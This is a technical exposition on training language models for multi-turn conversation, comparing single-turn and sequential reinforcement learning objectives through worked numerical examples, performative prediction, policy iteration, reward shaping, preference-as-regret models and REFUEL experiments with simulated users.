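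Suppose the current policy produces every context after the opening one, which still comes from D₁, but each response is credited only with its own score. If p is the probability of asking, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of asking is p(1 − p) times the difference in credit between the question and the draft. With immediate scores, this difference is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so training makes asking rarer, whereas with Q-values at γ = 1 it is 1.3 − 1.1 = +0.2, so training makes asking more common. Training on its own contexts may make the model better at repairing a bad draft, but it doesn't change the immediate scores of 0.6 and 0.3 at the first turn, so training on those scores still makes asking rarer there.

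Because the model uses the same weights in every context, training on later contexts can change its first choice in a conversation by accident. But the training signal does not make that change more likely to favour asking when asking leads to a good outcome.

A penalty for departing from the reference policy reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reference policy asks 10% of the time, β is 0.1, and the second turn goes as well as possible after either choice. If the penalty applies only to the first choice, the single-turn optimum asks about 0.6% of the time and the sequential optimum about 45%.

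The table gives the best possible second-turn scores, which a model in training may not reach. The question's Q-value exceeds the draft's 1.1 only if the second response scores more than 0.8. If the model handles the user's clarification badly and scores only 0.7, the question's Q-value is 1.0, and the sequential gradient also makes asking rarer. Since the policy produces its own contexts, it then sees fewer answered questions and has less chance to learn how to use them. So a correct objective does not guarantee that training finds its optimum. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the speed of ordinary policy gradient methods depends on how well the starting contexts cover those the best policy visits, and that no method based only on gradients can avoid this dependence, even with exact gradients. A dataset of answered questions helps because it can teach the second turn before the model has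 learned to ask.

The result of the example also depends on the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in the scores for each context. Adding 0.3 to every score in contexts that follow a draft would raise the draft's return to 1.4 and make drafting the best choice over the whole conversation.

### Retraining on the model's own conversations

Developers can reduce covariate shift without a simulated user by repeatedly deploying the model, logging its conversations and training a new model on the logs. With each round, the contexts in the logs get closer to those that will occur in deployment. However, if each logged context is paired with an immediate score, the process will not necessarily end at the sequential optimum.

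*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop, in which predictions change what they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two kinds of solution. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it brings about, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when every model is measured on the data that model brings about.

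This applies to conversation if the model is the policy, the data are the contexts the policy produces, and the loss is the negative of the immediate score. In conversations of fixed length at γ = 1, the average score over a policy's own contexts is its return divided by the number of turns, so the performatively optimal policy is the sequential optimum. The policy that drafts and then revises as well as possible is stable. Its logs contain openings and conversations that began with a draft, and it already gives the highest-scoring response in every one of those contexts, so retraining would leave its return at 1.1. The policy that asks is optimal but not stable. Its logs contain the same openings, where a draft scores higher than a question, so one round of retraining on immediate scores makes it draft.

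If each round uses the newly deployed model as its reference, a KL penalty may slow this down but not stop it. At β = 1, one round multiplies the odds of asking by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. After ten rounds the odds have fallen by a factor of about 20, the same as after one round at β = 0.1.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the coin comes up heads with probability ½ + (μ + εθ)X, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. The model predicts ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The stable model's prediction exactly matches the probability of heads that results from it. The optimal model's prediction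 is slightly too extreme, but a more extreme prediction makes the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. The optimal model's loss is about 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

The gap is small there, but it can be much larger. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together if the loss curves steeply enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee can be too loose to be useful, using an example in which the stable model is the worst possible one. In a simple version, the model is a single number θ, which produces a data point z = 0.75θ and has loss θ²/2 − θz. For a fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and moves it towards zero. But the loss on the data the model produces is −θ²/4, which is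 highest at zero. Each round of retraining therefore lowers the loss on the latest data but raises it on the data the new model produces.

Retraining does not always converge, either. The convergence theorem requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), and the data to change only slightly when the model changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that if any one of these conditions fails, convergence is not guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. The loss of a large language model is not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem does not carry over to conversation, although the distinction between stable and optimal solutions does.

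Miller and colleagues conclude that a learner must anticipate its effects on the data instead of repeatedly reacting to them. IterPO, a method from Jiang and colleagues, does this within the same cycle of deployment and retraining. For each logged response, it adds up the discounted rewards from that turn to the end of the conversation. It fits a model to these totals to estimate the deployed policy's Q-function, then runs ordinary single-turn GRPO with this model as the reward model. The training software and the contexts can be the same as in retraining on immediate scores. In the landlord example, changing the labels from 0.6 and 0.3 to 1.1 and 1.3 is enough to change the first choice.

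IterPO still depends on what the deployed policy tried. If the policy never asked about the deposit, the logs contain no conversations that follow that question, and the Q-value estimated for asking it is a guess. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting data with a more varied policy, for instance by prompting the model to adopt randomly chosen characteristics. The logged returns then come from a policy other than the one being improved, so they need a statistical correction.

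### A bound on the loss from using the reference policy's contexts

Chen and colleagues argue that the single-turn optimum is nearly as good as the sequential one if training keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Their theorem puts a number on "nearly". They use conversations of T turns without discounting, with scores between 0 and 1, and divide the return by T. Call the resulting sequential objective J. The stepwise objective J_step is the same average, except that the reference policy produces the contexts:

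J(π) = (1/T) · Σ E[r(x, y)], with x from d_t^π and y from π(·|x);

J_step(π) = (1/T) · Σ E[r(x, y)], with x from d_t^ref and y from π(·|x).

Both objectives lie between 0 and 1. The theorem applies only to policies in a *trust region*, which here means those whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most η in every context.

Let Δ be the largest absolute difference between J and J_step for any policy in the region. J_step is at most Δ too high at its own optimum and at most Δ too low at the optimum of J. The policy that maximises J_step therefore has a J value at most 2Δ below the highest in the region.

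Δ can be bounded because J and J_step are equal at the reference policy π_ref, where they use the same contexts. For another policy π, they can therefore differ by at most the change in J from π_ref to π plus the change in J_step. Both changes depend on the total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to √(KL/2), which is at most √(η/2) here.

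No score exceeds 1, so J_step changes by at most twice the total variation distance, which is at most √(2η). For J, the proof uses the performance difference lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues also state. In this setting it is:

J(π) − J(π_ref) = (1/T) · Σ E[A_t^ref(x, y)], with x from d_t^π and y from π(·|x).

The advantages are those of the reference policy, but the new policy produces the contexts. Since an advantage compares two sums of at most T scores, its size is at most T, and J changes by at most T · √(2η). Adding the two changes gives Δ ≤ (T + 1) · √(2η), and doubling that gives the bound:

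J(best for J) − J(best for J_step) ≤ 2√2 · (T + 1) · √η.

For a fixed η, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of turns, which gives the order T√η in the theorem.

This derivation gives a looser bound than necessary, since the bound is above zero even at T = 1, where the two objectives are identical. Comparing the contexts directly gives a smaller one. If both policies run with the same users and the same random draws, their conversations stay identical until the policies choose different responses. This happens with probability at most √(η/2) per turn, so the contexts at turn t differ with probability at most (t − 1) · √(η/2). Averaging over the turns and doubling gives a bound of (T − 1) · √(η/2), which is zero for a single turn.

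| η | T | Bound by Chen and colleagues | Bound from comparing contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 1.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 5.94 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 3 | 11.3 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 20 | 59.4 | 13.4 |

J lies between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. At η = 0.01, the published bound is uninformative even for three turns, while the tighter bound is useful for three turns but not for twenty. At η = 1, neither bound is useful for either length.

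Chen and colleagues defend the theorem's relevance by reporting that the KL loss in their training runs stayed below 0.0005. If that were the largest divergence in any context, their bound for three turns would be 0.25, which is more than the method's gain of under 0.10 on its held-out test. But the reported loss is an average over the training data, whereas the theorem requires a limit that holds in every context. Training software also commonly averages this loss over tokens. If theirs did, a response of 6,000 tokens, about the longest they allowed, could have a divergence of 3.

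For chat models the divergences can be far larger. Gao and colleagues report values between about 16 and 122 for the models they trained. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful information once the divergence reaches 2, because its upper bound on the total variation distance is then 1, the largest value that distance can have. Even if 122 is the total for a five-turn conversation, the average is about 24 per turn. With divergences this large, the theorem gives no reason to expect the single-turn optimum to be close to the sequential one. The two may still be close for other reasons, such as the nature of the task. The theorem applies to any task with bounded scores, so it cannot explain why single-step training might suit code better than conversation.

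A small bound would also not show that the single-turn optimum is close to the best policy overall, because the theorem compares only policies inside the trust region. In the two-turn example, a reference policy might ask 10% of the time and already handle the second turn as well as possible. At η = 0.01, a policy in the region could then ask between about 6% and 14.5% of the time. The single-turn optimum in that range asks 6% of the time and has a return of 1.112, while the sequential optimum asks 14.5% of the time and has a return of 1.129. These returns differ by only 0.017, but a policy that always asks, which is outside the region, would have a return of 1.3.

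## What the single-turn optimum is greedy for

The single-turn optimum is greedy for the score, so the result depends on what the score measures. Single-turn training is therefore not necessarily short-sighted, even though it looks that way in the two-turn example.

Let f(x, y) be any function that scores a response y in a context x. The exponential formula for the single-turn optimum holds with f in place of r, so as β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest f. Jiang and colleagues treat single-turn optimisation as an operation that takes any score function and returns the policy that maximises it separately in every context. GRPO approximates this operation. A developer can therefore change how much future turns count by changing only the score, as IterPO does.

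Take the landlord example at γ = 1, with a starting policy that asks about the deposit in 10% of conversations. After a draft, this policy already gives the best possible second response, worth 0.5. After a question, it makes poor use of the user's answer and scores only 0.4, although 1.0 is possible. Its return is 0.9 · 1.1 + 0.1 · 0.7 = 1.06. Four functions could serve as the score for the first response:

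| What the score measures | Draft | Question | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward, r | 0.6 | 0.3 | Draft |
| Q-function of the starting policy | 1.1 | 0.7 | Draft |
| Optimal Q-function, Q* | 1.1 | 1.3 | Question |
| Optimal advantage, A* | −0.2 | 0 | Question |

The greedy policy for r is the sequential optimum at γ = 0. The starting policy's Q-function includes the second turn, but the question's value under it depends on what the starting policy would do with the answer. Q* is the value with the best possible responses from the second turn onwards. A* is Q* minus V*, the best return available from the context, which is 1.3 here. Subtracting V* from both responses' Q* values doesn't change which is higher, so Q* and A* lead to the same choice.

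### The performance difference lemma

Working out what greed for a Q-function achieves requires an exact formula for the difference in return between two policies. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove one that researchers now call the performance difference lemma, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces it back to work by Howard in 1960. The bound for policies near the reference policy used a special case. For any two policies π and π′,

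J_seq(π′) − J_seq(π) = Σ γ^(t−1) · E[A_t^π(x, y)], with x from d_t^π′ and y from π′(·|x).

As in that bound, the advantages are those of the old policy, here π.

To prove it, let π′ conduct a conversation and calculate the following quantity at each turn:

r(x_t, y_t) + γ · V_{t+1}^π(x_{t+1}) − V_t^π(x_t).

We multiply each turn's quantity by γ^(t−1) and add up the turns. The values V^π at the turns in between cancel, as they did in the token-level problem, and V^π is zero after the last turn, so the sum is the return of the conversation minus V_1^π(x₁). Both policies face the same distribution of openings, so this averages to J_seq(π′) − J_seq(π). We then average each turn's quantity over the user's possible replies. The first two terms become Q_t^π(x_t, y_t) by definition, and subtracting V_t^π(x_t) leaves the advantage.

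In the landlord example, the starting policy's return is 1.06, so drafting has an advantage of +0.04 and asking has an advantage of −0.36. In the context with an answered question, the best response has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. A policy that always asks and then uses the answer well therefore gains −0.36 + 0.6 = 0.24, which raises the return from 1.06 to 1.3, even though the starting policy's Q-values rank asking below drafting.

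*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives the lemma with the roles exchanged, so the contexts come from the old policy and the Q-values from the new one. If the new policy continues the conversation, asking is worth 0.2 more than drafting. The new policy asks 90 percentage points more often, so this difference contributes 0.18. Answered questions make up 10% of the old policy's second-turn contexts, and the new policy scores 0.6 higher in them, which contributes 0.06. The total is again 0.24. Logged contexts are therefore enough to measure an improvement, but only if we know how the new policy would continue from them.

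### One step of policy improvement

The policy improvement theorem that Jiang and colleagues use now has a short proof. Its condition is that in every context

E[Q^π(x, y)] with y from π′ ≥ E[Q^π(x, y)] with y from π.

The right-hand side is V^π(x), so the average advantage of the new policy's responses is at least zero in every context. Every term in the lemma is then at least zero, so π′ has at least as high a return as π from every opening. The greedy policy for Q^π meets the condition because it maximises the left-hand side.

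Choosing actions greedily by immediate reward has no such guarantee. The optimal policy asks a question, but retraining it on immediate scores can make it write a draft instead. Training it on its own Q-values would leave its behaviour unchanged.

The condition must hold in every context, which is hard to guarantee when the same weights handle all of them. Suppose the old policy always drafts, but would score 1.0 after a question if it asked one. Asking then has an advantage of 1.3 − 1.1 = +0.2. An update makes the model ask every time, but also makes it worse at handling answered questions, so its score there drops from 1.0 to 0.4. In the old policy's contexts, the new policy looks better by 0.2, because none of those contexts contains an answered question. The actual change in return is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on a policy-optimisation algorithm, also warns that performance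 can fall if training has neglected a state that the new policy visits more often.

Kakade and Langford's remedy is to follow the new policy in each context with probability α and the old policy otherwise. In this example, the mixed policy has a return of 1.1 + 0.2α − 0.6α². The 0.2α term is the advantage measured in the old contexts. The 0.6α² term is the damage, which is quadratic because it occurs only when the new policy's choice is made at both turns. The mixed policy has a higher return than the old one for any α between 0 and 1/3, and the largest gain is about 0.017, at α = 1/6. The paper proves a lower bound of this shape for any Markov decision process. A small enough step therefore raises the return if the average advantage in the old contexts is positive, even when a full step would lower it.

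Developers also have to estimate the Q-values. Jiang and colleagues extend their theorem to a policy trained with a KL penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the current policy. If the estimates are within ε of the true Q-values for every response in every context, and training falls short of the best penalised score by δ, the return changes by at least

(1 / (1 − γ)) · E[β · KL(π′ ‖ π) − δ − 2ε],

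where the average is over the contexts that π′ visits. At γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 10, so an error of 0.01 in the Q-values could cost up to 0.2. Their experiments set β to zero. The expression then cannot be positive, so the theorem limits how much harm one step can do without promising a gain.

### The second step and the data it needs

Policy iteration alternates between estimating the current policy's Q-function and switching to the policy that is greedy with respect to that Q-function. With exact Q-values, the landlord example takes two steps.

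| Policy | First response | Score after a draft | Score after a question | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Asks 10% of the time | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.06 |
| After one step | Always drafts | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| After two steps | Always asks | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

At the first step, the Q-value is 1.1 for drafting and 0.7 for asking, so the new policy stops asking. It also switches to the best response in contexts where the user has answered a question, although it no longer reaches them. This raises the Q-value of asking to 1.3, so the policy asks again after the second step.

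After the first step, the policy is the same one that training on immediate reward would produce. The two methods diverge at the second step because the Q-values change from 1.1 and 0.7 to 1.1 and 1.3. The immediate scores are still 0.6 and 0.3, so more training on them does not change the policy.

In a conversation of T turns, exact policy iteration reaches the optimal policy in at most T steps. At the last turn the Q-value is the immediate score, so the first step makes the last response optimal in every context. The second step evaluates the second-to-last turn with an optimal last response following it, so it makes that turn optimal too, and this continues back to the first turn. One step of improvement can therefore leave a long conversation far from the optimum, even though that step takes all later turns into account.

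The step from 1.1 to 1.3 depends on data that the current policy does not produce. As with IterPO, logs from a policy that always drafts contain no evidence about the value of asking. The starting policy's logs contain questions, but the returns after asking average only 0.7 because they reflect how that policy used the answers. Pooling the two sets of logs would therefore make asking look like a mistake, even though it is now the better choice.

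Kakade and Langford avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can start from contexts drawn from a fixed distribution that its designer chooses. For a language model, a developer could supply a transcript in which the user has already answered, let the current policy respond, and find that the response scores 1.0. With a KL penalty, the policy also still asks some questions, but perhaps very few. At β = 0.1, after one step on the starting policy's Q-values, the policy asks a question in about 2 of every 1,000 conversations.

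Following the gradient in small steps does not remove the difficulty. Kakade and Langford describe a task with only two states, where improving behaviour in the first makes the policy visit the second less often. The second state's share of visits starts at 20% and falls as low as one in ten million during training. Progress stalls for a very long time because the policy hardly ever reaches the state where its behaviour still needs to improve.

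Errors in estimated values can also disrupt policy iteration. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), policy iteration improves the policy steadily until it is optimal if it stores a separate value for every state. If it approximates the values with a model, it may oscillate or diverge, even with unlimited data.

### Scores that already contain the best future

With Q* as the score, one round of single-turn training is enough to reach an optimal policy. The proof uses the performance difference lemma, with an optimal policy, π*, as the old policy. No response has a positive A*, because none can beat the best return available from its context. The greedy policy for Q* always picks a response whose A* is zero, so every term in the lemma is zero and the greedy policy has the same return as π*.

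The lemma also splits any other policy's loss into parts. The starting policy loses 0.2 in the 90% of conversations where it drafts, and 0.6 in the other 10%, where it handles answered questions badly. Weighted by frequency, these losses are 0.18 and 0.06, which add up to the gap between 1.06 and 1.3.

If a KL penalty applies at every turn, the correct score is a version of Q* that subtracts future penalties. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimal policy for the whole conversation then has the same exponential form as the single-turn optimum, with this Q-function in place of the reward.

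Q* is hard to learn from logged conversations because logged returns show what some policy achieved, not the best it could have achieved. Jiang and colleagues give this as their reason for estimating the current policy's Q-function instead. Training labels for Q* would require finding the best next response in every context, which is another optimisation problem, and repeating that optimisation on the same data would soon lead to responses unlike any in the data.

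Unlike Q*, A* can replace the reward in the sequential problem without changing which policies are optimal. This follows from a theorem about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on the 1999 paper of that name by Ng, Harada and Russell, gives an example of shaping going wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the bonus on every lap.

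Ng, Harada and Russell's solution gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and adds only differences in potential:

F(x, y, x′) = γ · Φ(x′) − Φ(x).

A lap around a circle then earns nothing extra at γ = 1, because the learner pays back on the way out what it gained on the way in. To see that the optimal policies stay the same, start from the equation that defines Q*:

Q*(x, y) = E[r(x, y) + γ · max Q*(x′, y′)],

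where the maximum is over the next response y′. Subtract Φ(x) from both sides, then add and subtract γ · Φ(x′) inside the average:

Q*(x, y) − Φ(x) = E[r(x, y) + F(x, y, x′) + γ · max(Q*(x′, y′) − Φ(x′))].

This is the same equation for a problem with reward r + F, so that problem's optimal Q-function is Q* − Φ. Since Φ(x) is the same for every response in a context, the best response does not change. In undiscounted tasks that end, the final state must have zero potential.

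If Φ = V*, the average shaped reward is r(x, y) + γ · E[V*(x′)] − V*(x), which is A*(x, y). In the landlord example, V* is 1.3 at the opening, 0.5 after a draft and 1.0 after a question. The shaped reward is therefore 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.3 = −0.2 for drafting and 0.3 + 1.0 − 1.3 = 0 for asking, as in the first table. Because the immediate reward now accounts for later turns, a policy that greedily maximises it is also optimal for the whole conversation.

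Comparisons leave arbitrary constants in a reward model. These constants resemble half of a shaping term, because they depend on the present context, like −Φ(x), but are not guaranteed to come with a matching γ · Φ(x′) for the next context. Kim and colleagues note that the missing half makes no difference in a bandit, which has no next context, but affects the value of earlier steps in a sequential problem.

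### Reading preferences as regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that a learned reward model may measure the optimal advantage, rather than immediate reward as is usually assumed. If so, single-response RLHF has been optimising something close to the right quantity for conversation.

Their argument starts from how people compare behaviour. In one example, people compare two stretches of a task in which every step costs one point. Each stretch takes two steps, for a total reward of −2, but the first follows the best route to the goal, while the second leaves the traveller four points worse off than the best route would have. People would be indifferent between the two if their preferences depended only on the reward collected so far, but would choose the first about 98% of the time if their preferences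 depended on *regret*, the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best course.

For a single response with a predictable outcome, regret at γ = 1 is

V*(x) − [r(x, y) + V*(x′)],

the best return available before the response minus the reward it earns and the best return available afterwards. When the outcome is random, this would blame a good question for an unhelpful reply. Knox and colleagues therefore add back the part due to luck, which is [r(x, y) + V*(x′)] − Q*(x, y). The terms in brackets cancel, leaving V*(x) − Q*(x, y), or −A*(x, y). The probability that a rater prefers response a to response b is then

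P(a preferred to b) = σ(A*(x, a) − A*(x, b)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with A* in place of r. Given enough comparisons, a sufficiently flexible reward model learns A* plus a constant for each context. Single-turn training ignores these constants, so it greedily maximises A*, and without a penalty its optimum is the sequential optimum. The training code is the same whether we interpret the learned reward as r or A*.

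In the landlord example, raters who judge immediate reward prefer the draft about 57% of the time, and raters who judge regret prefer the question about 55% of the time. The fitted model contains only the percentages, so neither it nor the training run that uses it shows whether the raters were judging immediate reward or regret.

Knox and colleagues argue that their reading also removes the awkward assumption that γ is 0. Developers of ChatGPT and similar assistants learned a reward for use in conversation, then optimised it as if γ were 0, without explaining why. Their data could not determine γ, because comparisons between single responses yield the same fitted reward at any γ. If that reward is A*, the best immediate score is zero in every context, so the best future total is also zero and the greedy response is optimal for any γ.

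The two readings differ only if a comparison stops before the full consequences of the behaviour are seen. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the readings agree when two stretches of behaviour start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. Comparisons between single messages in the middle of a conversation stop long before the end.

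Knox and colleagues also tested what happens if a developer mistakes the fitted advantage for an ordinary reward and adds it up over an episode. They used gridworlds, small simulated grids where an agent moves between cells, collects rewards and can enter a cell that ends the episode. The preferences all came from a program that followed the regret model, so the experiments show what would happen if people judged by regret, not whether they do.

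When the researchers shifted the fitted function in 90 small gridworlds so that its highest value in every state was exactly zero, acting greedily on it performed the same as maximising its sum over the episode. Without the shift, performance sometimes differed, mostly because of a bias about when to stop. If the fitted scores around some loop added up to more than zero, maximising the sum meant repeating the loop forever. If every loop added up to less than zero, it meant ending the episode, whether or not that was the better choice. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and this rule predicted the direction of the difference in 73 of them.

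Another remedy was to include comparisons in which the agent had already finished and stayed put for no reward. In 30 larger gridworlds, this brought the highest values closer to zero. Without these comparisons, maximising the sum did poorly, while acting greedily on the same function was much less affected. When the errors were small, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the fitted advantage as its reward than with the true reward.

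These results complicate the case for moving from single-turn to multi-turn training with the same reward model, because the move can produce a worse policy if raters judge by regret. If a fitted model matches A* exactly except for the extra 0.3 after a draft in the earlier example, single-turn training still teaches the assistant to ask. Training on the sum over the conversation teaches it to draft instead, because −0.2 + 0.3 is greater than 0. A similar constant on every later turn would reward the assistant for prolonging the conversation.

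### Which future the rater imagines

This whole argument depends on raters estimating A*, which requires knowing how users will react and the best response to each reaction. Knox and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that regret predicts human choices better than the reward collected so far, but they say that regret does not describe all human preferences. A rater's preferences can depart from regret if the rater misjudges the value of future rewards or assumes the wrong policy will choose the later responses.

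A rater who foresees only half the value of the second turn prefers the draft, at 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, to the question, at 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80. The fitted score then acts like a Q-function with γ = 0.5. More generally, suppose the fitted scores differ from Q* by at most ε, apart from a constant in each context. They can overrate the greedy response by ε and underrate the best response by ε, so the greedy response has an A* of at least −2ε. By the performance difference lemma, the greedy policy loses at most 2ε per turn, or 2εT over T undiscounted turns. This bound grows only linearly with T, but the question's true lead over the draft is only 0.2, so errors slightly above 0.1 in opposite directions are enough to reverse the choice.

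Imagining the wrong policy has a different effect, because it changes which Q-function the score is fitted to. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that the optimal advantage treats all behaviour as if an optimal policy had produced it and would continue it. They define regret as V* minus the Q-value of the policy that was actually acting. V* cancels when two responses to the same context are compared, so only the Q-values matter. If the rater imagines ideal responses from then on, the fitted score is Q* plus a constant. If the rater imagines the present model continuing, the score is that model's own Q-function plus a constant, and single-turn training achieves one step of policy improvement.

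*SP3O* (2026) considers the second kind of rater more plausible, because that rater only needs to understand what happens under this particular policy, which may be a small part of everything that could happen. Someone who has watched an assistant ask questions and fail to use the answers can judge its questions accurately without knowing what a perfect assistant would do. But the judgement soon goes out of date as training changes the policy. In the landlord example, a rater who has watched the starting policy values the question at 0.7. After one round of training the correct value is 1.3, so the developer needs new comparisons for the second step.

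Raters can do more harm when they assume the model will continue better than it does. Suppose they score the question at 1.3, but the training contexts contain no answered questions, so the model never learns to use the answers. After training on these scores, the model asks every time and then gets only 0.4 on the second turn, so its return falls from 1.06 to 0.7. The same scores would have been right for a model that also trained on the second turn, so the choice of contexts can decide the outcome even when the score is Q*.

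Raters may also differ in how they expect the conversation to continue. Kim and colleagues argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it continues, and that their preference can switch if they expect it to go badly. They base this on psychological research into how people simulate outcomes and compare them with alternatives. If half the raters in the landlord example expect the second response after a question to score 1.0 and the other half expect 0.4, raters prefer the question in about 48% of comparisons and the fitted score favours the draft. The two options tie when about two thirds of raters expect 1.0.

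Cho and colleagues describe a related problem in pooled data. In their example, one state leads to the better result under a weak policy, and a different state does under an optimal policy. If the learner has no information about which policy produced which data, the preferences look contradictory, and it models the contradiction as random noise. Their solution, developed for simulated robots, is to label each piece of behaviour with the policy that produced it. In chat, the labels would help only if raters had the right policy in mind, and a rater who sees two isolated messages has little basis for predicting how either model would continue.

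### When immediate reward is enough

A score that leaves out the future can still give the right policy. The optimal value of a response is Q*(x, y) = r(x, y) + γ · E[V*(x′)]. If the future term, γ · E[V*(x′)], is the same for every response in a context, the response with the highest immediate reward is optimal.

The simplest case is a response that does not affect what comes later. If a user asks for a translation and then for an unrelated recipe, the quality of the translation does not change how easy the recipe is to write. The context depends on the translation, because the transcript contains it, but the best future value stays the same. The last response in a conversation also meets the condition.

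Responses may also lead to different contexts that are equally good. If the best second response after a draft were worth 1.0, as it is after a question, the returns would be 1.6 for drafting first and 1.3 for asking first, so drafting first would be right. This could happen if the user corrected a wrong guess and the assistant could then write the email just as well. Training on A* as a reward is an extreme case, because the best future value is then zero in every context.

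Maximising immediate reward can be optimal even when responses don't have exactly equal future values. Suppose that, within each context, the expected best future value differs between responses by at most s. The response with the highest immediate reward then falls short of the best Q* by at most γs, and the performance difference lemma gives a limit on the loss over the whole conversation. In the original example, s is 0.5 at the first turn and 0 at the second, so the limit is 0.5, while the actual loss is 0.2. There would be no loss if the question's lead in future value were no larger than the draft's immediate lead of 0.3.

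The condition can fail when conversations vary in length, even if every turn is equally easy. If a dull answer makes the user leave, all the reward from later turns is lost, but an immediate score counts only the dullness. A poor response loses less reward in tasks where the next attempt can repair it, a property researchers call one-step recoverability.

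## Experiments with simulated users and negotiation partners

The loss from maximising immediate reward depends on how users react to the policy, so researchers cannot calculate it from theory alone. Experiments to measure it need tens of thousands of conversations and often have to restart a conversation from the middle, so language models play the other party, such as a user with follow-up questions or a buyer haggling over a price.

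### Two continuations from the same context

REFUEL, the method from Gao and colleagues, trains a policy on pairs of conversations that share a beginning. The training program draws an opening request from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks and general chat, and picks a length of one to five turns. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then holds a conversation of that length with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that simulates the user. Next, the program returns to a random turn, samples a second response from the policy, and continues the conversation from there to the same length. An existing reward model scores both complete conversations.

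The difference between the two final scores becomes the target of a regression. Let y and y′ be the two responses in context x, and R and R′ the final scores of their conversations. The best penalised update multiplies the current policy, π_old, by exp(Q/β) and rescales, so taking logarithms and subtracting one response from the other removes the rescaling constant:

β · [log(π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)) − log(π_new(y′|x) / π_old(y′|x))] = Q(x, y) − Q(x, y′).

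The Q-values on the right are unknown, but R − R′ equals their difference on average. REFUEL therefore trains the new policy to minimise the squared error between the left-hand side and R − R′. A least-squares fit to a noisy target approaches the target's average, which here is the difference in Q-values, so REFUEL does not have to train the separate value network that PPO would need.

Fitting differences can also be easier than fitting values. Gao and colleagues give an example with two responses that are both worth 1 and a model that can only assign them opposite values. The model's squared error on the values is at least 1, but it can match their difference exactly by assigning 0 to both responses.

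The paper also proves that after N rounds on conversations of T turns, at least one of the trained policies has a return close to that of any chosen comparison policy. The gap is at most of order T/√N + T√(Cε), where ε is the regression's mean squared error and C is a ratio like the distribution mismatch coefficient, but covering responses as well as contexts. The bound is therefore loose when the comparison policy always asks about the deposit and the model almost never does.

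### Contexts and credit varied separately

Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with the other combinations of contexts and credit. The closest comparison is with REBEL, a single-turn method based on the same regression. Each trained policy held five-turn conversations with the simulated user, starting from 500 test prompts. GPT-4 compared these conversations with those of the original Llama 3 model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

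| Training method | Contexts | Response that training adjusts | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last-turn mixed | Dataset | Last | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| REBEL, last-turn online | Current policy | Last | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REBEL, multi-turn mixed | Dataset | Any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | Current policy | Any | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

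On-policy contexts and credit for later turns each raised the average by 2.7 points over ordinary single-response training, shown in the first row. REFUEL combines the two and gained 5.1 points, all but 0.3 of them in the first of its two rounds of training.

Ordinary training has the highest win rate at turn 1 but the lowest at turn 5, where it falls slightly below the original model. The length of the training conversations is a more likely cause than the trade-off in the landlord example, where the better conversation starts with the lower-scoring response. In the dataset, 54% of conversations have only one turn, so ordinary training gets much more practice at opening responses than the on-policy methods, which use all five lengths equally often. The trade-off also would not explain why the last-turn online method, which gives no credit for later turns, also scores 55.2% at turn 1.

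Conversation length also complicates the comparison at turn 5. Only about 3% of the dataset's conversations have five turns, against 20% of the simulated ones, so part of the apparent benefit of on-policy contexts may come from training on more long conversations. The number of fifth-turn examples cannot fully explain the benefit, because REFUEL chooses the turn to train at random within each conversation, and only about 4% of its examples train a fifth response.

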